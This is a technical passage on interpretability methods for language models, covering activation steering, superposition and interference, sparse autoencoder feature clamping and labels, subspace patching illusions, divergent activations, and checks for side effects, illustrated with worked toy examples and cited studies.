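How well researchers can hold the rest of a model fixed depends partly on which component they edit. Millière and Buckner follow Woodward in calling X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. The simplest intervention is to disable a neuron and see what the network can no longer do. But networks usually spread information about a property over many neurons, and a single neuron often carries information about several properties, so disabling it may change many things at once.

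Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which different coordinates solve the problem. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and stores them in two neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neurons hold 0.94 and −0.34. If an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero and rotates the result back, x₁ drops from 1 to 0.12, but x₂ also moves from 0 to −0.32. Setting both neurons to zero would have changed only x₁, so editing both neurons is more selective here than editing one.

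Iterative nullspace projection is a way of finding such coordinates in a trained model. To remove grammatical number, for example, researchers train a linear classifier to tell singular words from plural ones, then remove the direction it finds from every word's vector. They train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat, because several perpendicular directions may carry the same information. If the model then gets worse at a task, they infer that it had been using grammatical number. Millière and Buckner compare the procedure to an intervention that cuts one variable off from the system and leaves the other mechanisms intact.

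The comparison is exact only for information in directions perpendicular to the removed ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing 40 directions takes away about 1% of a random vector's squared length, which is unlikely to matter much. But a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to one of the removed directions loses at least 36% of its squared length.

Another method, activation patching, copies a component's activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher saves the model's activations on the prompt "The capital of France is", then runs "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. The model computed the copied values itself, so patching avoids the extreme strengths that clamping often needs. Patching replaces exactly the chosen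 component's activation, but the copy includes everything that differed there between the two runs, perhaps including associations with the French language or French food. The intervention may therefore be fat-handed, changing more than the target concept.

### How overlap produces interference

A change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis only if there are no more features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models represent more features than they have dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's core hypotheses.

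In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features they knew in advance. They trained each network to compress lists of artificial feature strengths into vectors with fewer dimensions and then recover the lists. The recovery step set negative values to zero. When features were often active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. For example, it arranged five rare features as a pentagon in a plane.

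The same overlaps determine how much steering one feature disturbs the others. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the feature directions, each of length 1. Pushing the activation by α along wᵢ changes the reading for feature j to

wⱼ·(h + αwᵢ) = wⱼ·h + α(wᵢ·wⱼ).

Steering feature i by α shifts the reading of feature j by α times the overlap of their directions, wᵢ·wⱼ. The shift is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues' networks often stored two features in exactly opposite directions, so raising one by α lowers the other by α.

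In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the overlaps are −0.5, so steering one feature by α changes each of the other two readings by −0.5α. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, which gives readings of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Steering feature 1 with α = 2 changes the readings to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The decoder sets negative readings to zero and returns 1.5, 0 and 0, so adding feature 1 has also erased feature 2.

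Ablation can cause a similar problem even when the ablated feature is absent. In the same starting state, feature 1 has a reading of −0.5 only because feature 2 is active. Removing direction 1 from the activation means adding 0.5w₁, which lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75.

Elhage and colleagues measure crowding by a feature's "dimensionality". For directions of length 1, this equals 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. It is also the feature's share of the total squared shift when someone steers along its direction. This share is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 2/3 for the three directions in a plane, 1/2 for a pair of opposite features and 2/5 for the pentagon.

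### A larger example

An example closer to the size of a language model has 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 features with random directions, or eight features per dimension. If we rotate the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis, the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of the 4,096 coordinates of wⱼ add up to 1, and because wⱼ points in a random direction, each square averages 1/4,096. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

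For any one target, the largest overlap with another feature is about 0.07. With α = 10, steering moves a typical non-target reading by about 0.16 and the most affected one by about 0.7. Each shift is small, but the squares of all 32,767 add up to 32,767 × α²/4,096, or about 8α², which is eight times the target's own squared shift.

A cleverer arrangement of the directions would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders:

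Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, where the sum runs over i ≠ j.

Dividing by d gives an average of at least (d − m)/m per feature, which is 7 in this example. The proof uses the d × d matrix of all overlaps and its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain directions. Every direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries, and therefore the eigenvalues, add up to d. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has its minimum of d²/m when m eigenvalues equal d/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m.

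The total of 8α² can exaggerate the damage. The activation has moved only a distance of α, but that movement appears in many readings because 32,768 readings of a vector with only 4,096 coordinates must partly measure the same things. The total does show that most of the squared change in the readings lies outside the target.

The model also has to work despite interference when nobody is steering it. Suppose 300 features are active at strength 1, slightly more than Templeton and colleagues found on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet. If their directions are random, their combined contribution to any other reading is typically √300/64, or about 0.27. Steering with α = 1 typically adds only 0.016, while α = 17 adds about as much as the 300 active features together. This is one reason to expect weak steering to do little harm and clamping a feature far above its normal range to do more.

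### Isolating one feature

No vector, wᵢ or any other, can move feature i alone if the other feature directions span the space, meaning that every vector is a combination of them. Such a vector v would need a nonzero dot product with wᵢ and a dot product of zero with every other feature direction. But a vector perpendicular to all the other directions would also be perpendicular to every combination of them, including itself, so it would have to be zero.

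With three directions in a plane, any two span the plane. In 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 independent directions span the space, and the larger example has 32,767 directions besides the target's. Therefore, no single vector can isolate a feature from all the others.

It may still be possible to change one feature without affecting the few others that are active on the same input. In the plane, suppose the user wants to raise feature 1 without disturbing feature 2. The vector w₁ + 0.5w₂ is perpendicular to w₂. Adding 4/3 times this vector raises the reading for feature 1 by 1, leaves the reading for feature 2 unchanged and lowers the reading for feature 3 by 1. If feature 3 was inactive, the decoder sets its negative reading to zero, so lowering it has no effect.

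In the larger example, protecting 300 active features means avoiding 300 of the 4,096 dimensions. A random target direction has only about 7% of its squared length in those dimensions. If the user removes that part, a push about 4% longer will raise the target by the same amount. The readings of inactive features will still move. The active features also change from token to token, so the user would need to identify them and compute a new vector each time. Making a fixed steering vector perpendicular to a few chosen directions is a version of the same idea that takes less computation.

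Training may arrange features in a way that makes this easier. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network stored the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions, even though it used superposition overall. If language models do the same, features that are active together may interfere very little with each other. But the networks did this only when they had enough room. With less, they placed correlated features close together, and with less still they merged them into a single direction. If a language model merges two concepts in this way, no steering vector can change one without changing the other.

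*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining it in general. Similarly, evidence that a steering vector doesn't change other active features on one prompt gives little assurance that it won't change them on a prompt that activates different features.

### What random directions leave out

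Real feature directions are not random. Random directions spread interference thinly over all features, but Elhage and colleagues' networks often concentrated it in small groups, where each feature overlapped strongly with a few others and not at all with features outside the group. The networks also tended to give opposite directions to features that rarely appeared together. If language models have a similar structure, steering will disturb some related concepts by far more than 1.6% of the push and leave many unrelated ones unchanged. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

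Some of the overlap between related concepts may be harmless. The Golden Gate Bridge is a bridge, so a model that represents it more strongly should probably also represent bridges more strongly, as part of the intended change. If the same vector also raised a feature for San Francisco's weather, this explanation would not apply, because a model can represent the bridge without representing the weather.

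The calculation also ignores thresholds. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, setting negative values to zero removed negative interference, and subtracting a small constant beforehand also removed small positive interference. Suppose, in the larger example, that later layers ignore any reading below 0.3 and that inactive features start at zero. With α = 5, steering would push only about 2 of the 32,767 other features over the threshold, but with α = 10 it would push about 900, and with α = 20 about 5,500. Side effects can therefore appear suddenly as α increases, even though every reading shifts in proportion to α. This could help explain why text gets worse at large steering coefficients, although a large push could damage text in other ways too.

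Toy networks provide some evidence that small overlaps can affect the output. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with small changes to the inputs, chosen to exploit the overlaps between features. As superposition developed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. Steering works through the same overlaps, but it makes one large change that slightly disturbs many features, while the attacks combine many small changes to disrupt one feature.

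Later layers can also weaken every other feature, even when the steering vector overlaps with none of them. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. If an activation has length 10 and the user adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length 14.1. After rescaling, everything in the original activation is only 71% as strong as it would have been without steering.

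On the other hand, a researcher may be able to read a feature from an activation even though no later layer uses it, in which case shifting the feature changes nothing in the output. Millière and Buckner give a similar example, in which someone throws block letters into a pond. An observer with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

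Finally, some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. Steering in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday would leave the circle and pass through points that don't clearly represent any day. Given these complications, it is unsurprising that overlap alone has predicted side effects poorly.

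### Encoding the activation again after a clamp

Clamping disturbs overlapping features, just as steering does. The user changes only one entry in the autoencoder's list of feature strengths, but the later layers don't receive that list. They receive the activation with (c − aᵢ)dᵢ added to it, which is the same kind of change that steering makes.

Running the encoder again on the edited activation makes the disturbance visible. In a common design, the encoder computes the strength of feature j as

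aⱼ = max(0, uⱼ·x + βⱼ),

where uⱼ is the direction along which it measures the feature and βⱼ is a constant. After the clamp, the expression uⱼ·x + βⱼ has changed by (c − aᵢ)(uⱼ·dᵢ). The strength of feature j therefore changes too, unless uⱼ is perpendicular to dᵢ or the expression was negative before the clamp and stays negative.

The three directions in a plane again provide an example. Suppose the encoder uses the feature directions and all the constants are zero. When only feature 2 is active, the list of strengths is 0, 1, 0. Clamping feature 1 at 2 changes the list to 2, 1, 0, which the decoder turns into the activation 2w₁ + w₂. Encoding that activation again gives 1.5, 0, 0. Feature 2 is now at 0, although the clamp left its strength at 1, and feature 1 is at 1.5 instead of the 2 the user chose.

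The result depends on the encoder as well as on the overlaps, because uⱼ and dⱼ can differ. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), clamping the second feature at 10 gave the activation (8, 8). An encoder with u₁ = (1, −0.75) and u₂ = (0, 1.25), and no constants, recovers the strengths 2 and 10 exactly. This is possible because there are only two features in two dimensions. With more features than dimensions, no encoder can have uⱼ·dᵢ = 0 for every pair of different features and also uᵢ·dᵢ = 1 for every feature.

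Interference can also make the order of several clamps matter. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties of hard interventions: those on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable cancels the first. Editing entries in a list satisfies both. But suppose two features use the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for both encoding and decoding, and the activation starts at zero. If someone clamps each feature at 10 in turn, encoding again between clamps, whichever feature they clamp first ends at 12.4 and the other at 10.

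Encoding the edited activation again at the same layer is a useful test because no later layer has processed it yet. Any change in another feature's strength must therefore come from overlap between the directions or from the encoder's own errors, not from the model's later computation on the stronger target concept. For closely related concepts, though, the overlap may be part of the intended change. By the next layer, both direct interference and effects computed from the target concept can contribute, and comparing feature strengths before and after the clamp no longer separates them.

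## Checking that the thing being moved is the named concept

Re-encoding an edited activation shows which other features a clamp has moved, but the user knows all of these features, including the clamped one, only by their labels. If the clamped feature's label is wrong, even a perfectly selective clamp changes the wrong concept. The usual test of a label is to steer with the feature and check whether the output changes as expected, but passing this test is weaker evidence for the label than it seems.

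Suppose a vector meant to make answers more honest instead makes them more hesitant, and graders rate hesitant answers as more honest. The honesty score rises although the model's honesty has not changed. In the earlier formula, ΔY = aδ + cε, the experimenter observes only ΔY, and here all of it comes from cε. The mislabeling becomes apparent only when someone uses the vector on a question where an honest answer would be confident.

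### Features that do and do not fit their labels

Ronge and colleagues tested feature labels on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using one sparse autoencoder for each of its 32 layers and about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels from the features' activity alone, so they did not reflect the effects of steering with those features. The researchers counted a feature as representing a concept only if it was active when the concept appeared in the input and changing it also changed the concept's role in the output.

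The paper describes its steering coefficient as multiplying the feature's current strength, but its list of settings describes the coefficient as multiplying the feature's vector, which would be ordinary vector addition. The second description fits the results better, since several features changed the output on prompts where they were probably inactive.

A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" passed both tests. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on the same passage in German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter" or "crema". Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. For a prompt about a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the unsteered model answered "100% Arabica coffee". When steered with a coefficient of −2, the model wrote "100% natural" and then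 described a product rich in protein. Three features for more abstract concepts (mourning, phrases like "would have", and lists) also behaved as their labels suggested.

A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin. When the feature was steered with a coefficient of −20, the model used other words, such as "casket". It could still describe the object, so steering had suppressed the letters "coff" rather than the concept of a coffin. Someone who tested the feature only on prompts about drinks would probably have seen coffee disappear and taken the label as confirmed. A feature labelled as relating to Morocco was likewise active on "morsel" and "morals".

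The feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" failed in a different way. When it was steered with a coefficient of −10, the model's advice on chemical experiments no longer mentioned protective glasses, which fits the label. But the steering also changed a sentence about photography. The unsteered model said that a photographer can adjust several settings to change the "exposure" of an image, while the steered model wrote "way a picture looks". Ronge and colleagues note that the feature may combine several concepts, the label may be wrong, or the steering may have failed, but the output alone does not show which.

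Labels can also fail to distinguish between features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, measured how active all five features were on them, and rescaled the results to make the features comparable. If the labels were informative, each feature should have scored highest on the ones chosen for its label.

| Words chosen to fit this label | Score of the feature with that label | Highest score on these words |
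|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the same feature) |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the same feature) |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

The matching feature came first on two of the five sets of words, where guessing would average one. The drinks feature may have done badly because the test gave it words without context. It was mostly active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", and was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. Its label doesn't describe this pattern. Another feature, labeled as discussions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

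The steering strength also affects which concept appears. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When the researchers steered with the only tennis feature in layer 16, the completion was soccer at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. A correctly labelled feature could produce this result if it overlaps slightly with other sports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's scores are 3 for baseball, 2.8 for soccer and 1 for tennis, and that each unit of steering adds 0.5 to soccer and 1.5 to tennis. Soccer then leads at a coefficient of 1, with 3.3, and tennis leads at 2, with 4. Chance could also explain the result, since each continuation is a single sample from the model.

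All of these are chosen examples. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their study doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses. Their dictionaries were also small, with about a thousandth as many features as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary split into eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary for Llama might separate exposure to chemicals from exposure in photography, but it might also contain more features with nearly identical labels.

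The paper concludes that the basic method works, but that nobody can tell from a feature's label whether the feature will behave as described. It recommends that researchers focus less on what features represent and more on how changing them affects the output. It compares this to drug approval, which requires systematic evidence about patients' outcomes but not a full account of how the drug works.

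This is good advice for controlling outputs, but labels still matter because people use them to predict what a feature will do on new prompts and to decide which prompts to try. Someone who believed the label "references to coffee" would have little reason to test a sentence about a funeral.

### What the comparison adds to a steering vector

The name of a steering vector can be wrong, because the two groups of prompts used to compute it may differ in more than the named concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing as differences that may end up in the vector.

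The example prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) show how easily a contrasting pair can differ in more than the named concept. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the two differ in medium and audience as well as formality. For truthfulness, one prompt asks for an accurate summary of an event and the other asks for made-up details. A vector built from such pairs might represent the difference between summarising and inventing rather than the difference between honesty and deception.

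The choice of comparison matters even when the target is a single word. Suppose a researcher takes the activation for "volcano" and subtracts the average activation for a set of other words. If the other words are all animals, the vector will include whatever distinguishes landscapes from living things. Most of that cancels if they are mountains and valleys instead, so more of what remains is specific to volcanoes. Changing the comparison set shifts the vector by the difference between the two sets' averages. The earlier "weddings" vector, which used a blank prompt for comparison, may also contain something common to all words.

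Multiple-choice questions hold the wording constant but can confound the concept with a particular answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether one statement entailed or contradicted another. On contradiction items, success almost always meant answering "contradiction", and failure meant answering "entailment". A vector built from the difference between successes and failures could therefore raise the score simply by favouring the word "contradiction". The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation, to extract a vector from the same kind of contrast. It reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%, which a vector that improved the model's logic should not have done.

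The paper tries three remedies. One balances the answer words across successes and failures, another removes the directions that feed directly into those words in the output, and the third swaps the labels in the templates.

Vectors built by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones may also reflect which answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built one vector from questions where the model favoured the correct answer and another from questions where it favoured the wrong one, averaging 80 correct-minus-wrong differences for each. The two vectors pointed in opposite directions along the measured axis. Someone who built a vector mostly from easy questions might call it "truthfulness" when it partly represents agreement with the model's existing preference.

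Different vectors can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors from seven types of prompt for each dataset, with 250 training samples each. On average, all seven types moved the model towards the target behaviour, and none was consistently best, but the vectors pointed in different directions. With each type, 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. The paper suggests the vectors are alternative straight-line approximations to a behaviour that no single direction captures. If so, success on average is poor evidence that a vector is the model's own direction for the concept.

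### The subspace illusion

A direction can pass two sensible tests for unrelated reasons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen in subspace patching, which copies only one direction of an activation from one run to another. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B changes B's activation to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

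The patch can change the output only if the activations differ along v between the two inputs and a change along v can affect the output. Both conditions should hold if v carries the concept, but they can also hold if v is the sum of two directions that each meet one condition. Activations differ along the first direction between inputs, but this has no effect on later computation. A change along the second could affect the output, but activations normally stay constant along it. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

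Their toy network takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals x. The third unit carries the information, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant because it is always zero. Now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), with readings along v of 5/√2 and 1/√2.
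2. The difference in readings, 4/√2, comes entirely from the first unit.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v means adding (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced x.

The third unit, which normally carries x, is still at 1. The patch worked by turning a difference in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one. The same mistake is possible with steering. Someone could find that (1, 1, 0) distinguishes large inputs from small ones, add it to the hidden activation, see the output rise, and wrongly conclude that it is the network's direction for x.

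Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by their effect on the output, to train a direction so that patching it would reverse the model's information about which name came first.

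Patching this direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward component in layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Earlier work had found that this component contributed little to the task, and patching all of it slightly increased the preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions in these hidden units are disconnected, because the next matrix multiplies them by zero. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction and patched along the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

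A direction in the residual stream did much better. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means the model usually switched to the other name. After removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention components don't read, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. Most steering is already done in the residual stream, so this illusion is less of a threat to steering than to claims about smaller components.

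Within two months, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and called the results facts about distributed representations. They applied the same test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the genuine carrier. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected, because the next step cancels it. After they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would have wrongly rejected the third unit.

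This result depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining direction, which is shorter than 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. But (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because both directions leave the same remainder. Their broader point therefore holds for the toy network, where the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one.

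Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the feed-forward component changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. The measure Makelov and colleagues preferred can show a large drop in the model's preference even when no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the preference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found nearly the same pattern: patching changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward component. The two groups largely agree on where the information is, but disagree about what to call a direction that affects the model's output without carrying that information.

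### Activations the model never produces

No input can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network, since the second unit is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and show that common interventions often create them. They tested mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other. Clamping a feature far above its maximum should have the same effect, and they note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

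Divergence is harmless when it doesn't affect later layers. If the next matrix W gives Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing that follows. Divergence can also be harmless if the model uses only part of the information in a direction. For example, if the output depends only on whether a reading is positive, moving that reading from 2 to 7 doesn't change the output, even though it may create an unnatural combination with other readings.

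Divergence can mislead when it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a mean-difference vector, the kind that activation steering uses. Class A inputs produce activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean of B from the mean of A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

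The next layer has three units, and the network classifies an input as A if their total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit. Adding the vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit, at 0.5. The network now classifies the input as A, but through a unit that no natural input of either class activates. Adding the vector to the other B activation also produces an A classification, but through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use. The classification alone therefore doesn't show whether the vector worked through a unit that A inputs normally use.

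This kind of intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, C, and a number that represents context. After steering, the model answers A when the number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. At 0.8, no unsteered input would produce C. An experimenter who tested only low values would see a successful intervention with no side effect.

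Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. A user who only wants the model to answer A can accept an abnormal route if it works in every context where they use it. But if a researcher wants to show how the model normally recognises A, the third unit makes the result misleading. A tester who suppresses a concept to learn how the model would behave without it can also be misled, because the model may be reacting to a state it would never otherwise reach.

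One safeguard is to project the edited activation back onto the region between natural activations of the desired class. In the example, this turns off the third unit and the answer no longer changes to A, so the original success depended on divergence. Grant and colleagues also trained alignment searches with a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They acknowledge that less divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden route is active, and that they have no general method for identifying the harmful cases.

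### How much freedom to allow the search

The concepts discussed so far each correspond to a straight direction. Some concepts may not, such as the days of the week, which models seem to arrange in a circle, so researchers might want to search for curved representations too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of allowing curved representations. The paper studies maps that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test a map, researchers change a variable by editing the activations and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

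Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can make any algorithm fit any network perfectly. One assumption is that the activations at each layer preserve all the information in the input. A sufficiently complex map can then work out the input, compute the desired answer itself, and choose activations that produce it. Because the map is responsible for the fit, the fit is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

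This also happened in practice. The researchers tested sentences like the one about Mary and John on Pythia, a family of open language models, including untrained versions with random weights. With a flexible map, interventions on the untrained models produced the predicted answer 100% of the time. Accuracy with linear maps approached 100% only as the model learned the task.

Linear maps may miss concepts that the model represents in other ways, while unrestricted maps can find concepts that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how much complexity to allow. But when they tested maps on names that had not appeared in training, the interventions mostly failed, which suggests that success on new material is better evidence than success on the training material. Difference-of-means vectors are much less likely to produce false findings of this kind, because averaging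 leaves little freedom to fit the data. Training a steering method directly to produce the desired output increases the risk.

### Checks to run before steering

No single check proves that a label is right, but each of these can show that it is wrong:

- Read texts on which the feature is weakly active as well as those on which it is strongest, and measure how often it is active. A feature for climate change should not be active on nearly every token.
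- Try words that share spelling but not meaning, and words that share meaning but not spelling. "Coffin" and "casket" would have exposed the coffee feature in layer 29.
- Steer in both directions and at several strengths, on prompts from unrelated contexts. If the output passes through soccer on the way to tennis, repeat the test with more samples before trusting either result.
- Rebuild a steering vector with different wording, lengths and comparison sets. If its direction or effect changes greatly, it depends on something besides the concept.
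- Change the way the model gives its answer, for example from letters to numbers, while keeping the vector and its strength fixed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses this test, along with random vectors of the same length to show how much any push of that size would do.
- Compare the edited activations with natural ones for the same concept, and see whether the effect survives when they are brought closer together.
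- If a training procedure found the direction, test it on new names, topics and templates, and run the same procedure on a model with random weights. If it works equally well there, its success says nothing about what the trained model represents.

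## Measuring and forecasting what else changes

A steering vector that changes the target concept may also change other behaviours. To find out, a tester runs the model with and without steering and scores the target behaviour along with a list of others. The answer depends on which behaviours are listed, how strong the steering is and which prompts the model receives. It also depends on how large a difference the tester would expect from chance or from adding any vector of the same size.

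### Scoring the target and everything else

An early test of this kind used facts about cities, verbs, occupations and other entities. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave a model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced part of its internal representation of Paris with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should answer "Asia" but still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak.

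The benchmark scores these two requirements separately. "Cause" is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value, and "Iso" is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. A third score averages them:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

The average alone can mislead, because an edit that did nothing would score 0% on Cause and about 100% on Iso, averaging 50%. In Llama 2 7B, on entities held out of training, replacing the whole representation averaged 40.5% and using sparse autoencoder features averaged 48.6%, both worse than no edit. The best method, which Huang and colleagues trained to change one attribute and leave the rest unchanged, averaged 60.1%.

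Editing a larger part of the representation generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. None of the five supervised methods could separate certain pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude, though language and continent did separate. A low Iso score isn't always a fault, because some changes to other attributes are part of the intended edit. Changing a city's country from France to Japan, for example, must also change its continent.

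Steering affects open-ended behaviour, so its effects need to be tested with a wider set of measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods on two Gemma models using 15 measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) instead measures a vector's effects by the autoencoder features it changes. This can reveal effects nobody thought to list, but the tester then relies on the features' labels.

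A test also needs several steering coefficients. In Yang and colleagues' results, side effects generally grew with the effect on the target, so a method can look more selective just because the tester used a lower strength. Plotting side effects against target effect for each method and comparing the whole curves avoids this. No activation steering method on either model beat a written prompt on the target without also causing more side effects overall. Weak steering sometimes improved other measures, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, which suggests that the vector's direction caused it, rather than the mere fact of disturbing the activations.

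The measured side effects depend on the test prompts as well as the steering strength. On the smaller Gemma model, difference-of-means vectors raised expression of the target concept by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. The answers' relevance to the instructions fell by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. Testing only in English would have measured the gain correctly but missed more than half of the loss of relevance in the other languages.

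### What random directions can show

Any large change to a model's activations might disturb its output, so testers also steer with random vectors for comparison. Random vectors can have effects of their own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate story events, steered the open model OLMo towards and away from events labelled "social". A random vector lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points relative to the random vector, and steering away lowered it by 17.8.

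A single random vector may not be typical. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used five, and its main results were nearly the same whichever one served as the comparison.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matched vectors by Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral prompts, a measure of how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions. In Qwen3-14B, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, changed the behaviour score by 4.23. Random directions matched to it in this way changed the score by 1.12 on average, about 26% as much, and none of the 320 did as well as the vector.

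However, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector produced 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but many other directions might have passed the same test, including some that should be labeled differently.

A control that looks stricter keeps the original pairs of prompts, swaps the positive and negative labels in about half of them, chosen at random, and rebuilds the vector. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original, so this control often keeps much of the direction it is supposed to remove. They recommend reporting the similarities alongside the result.

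### Many comparisons

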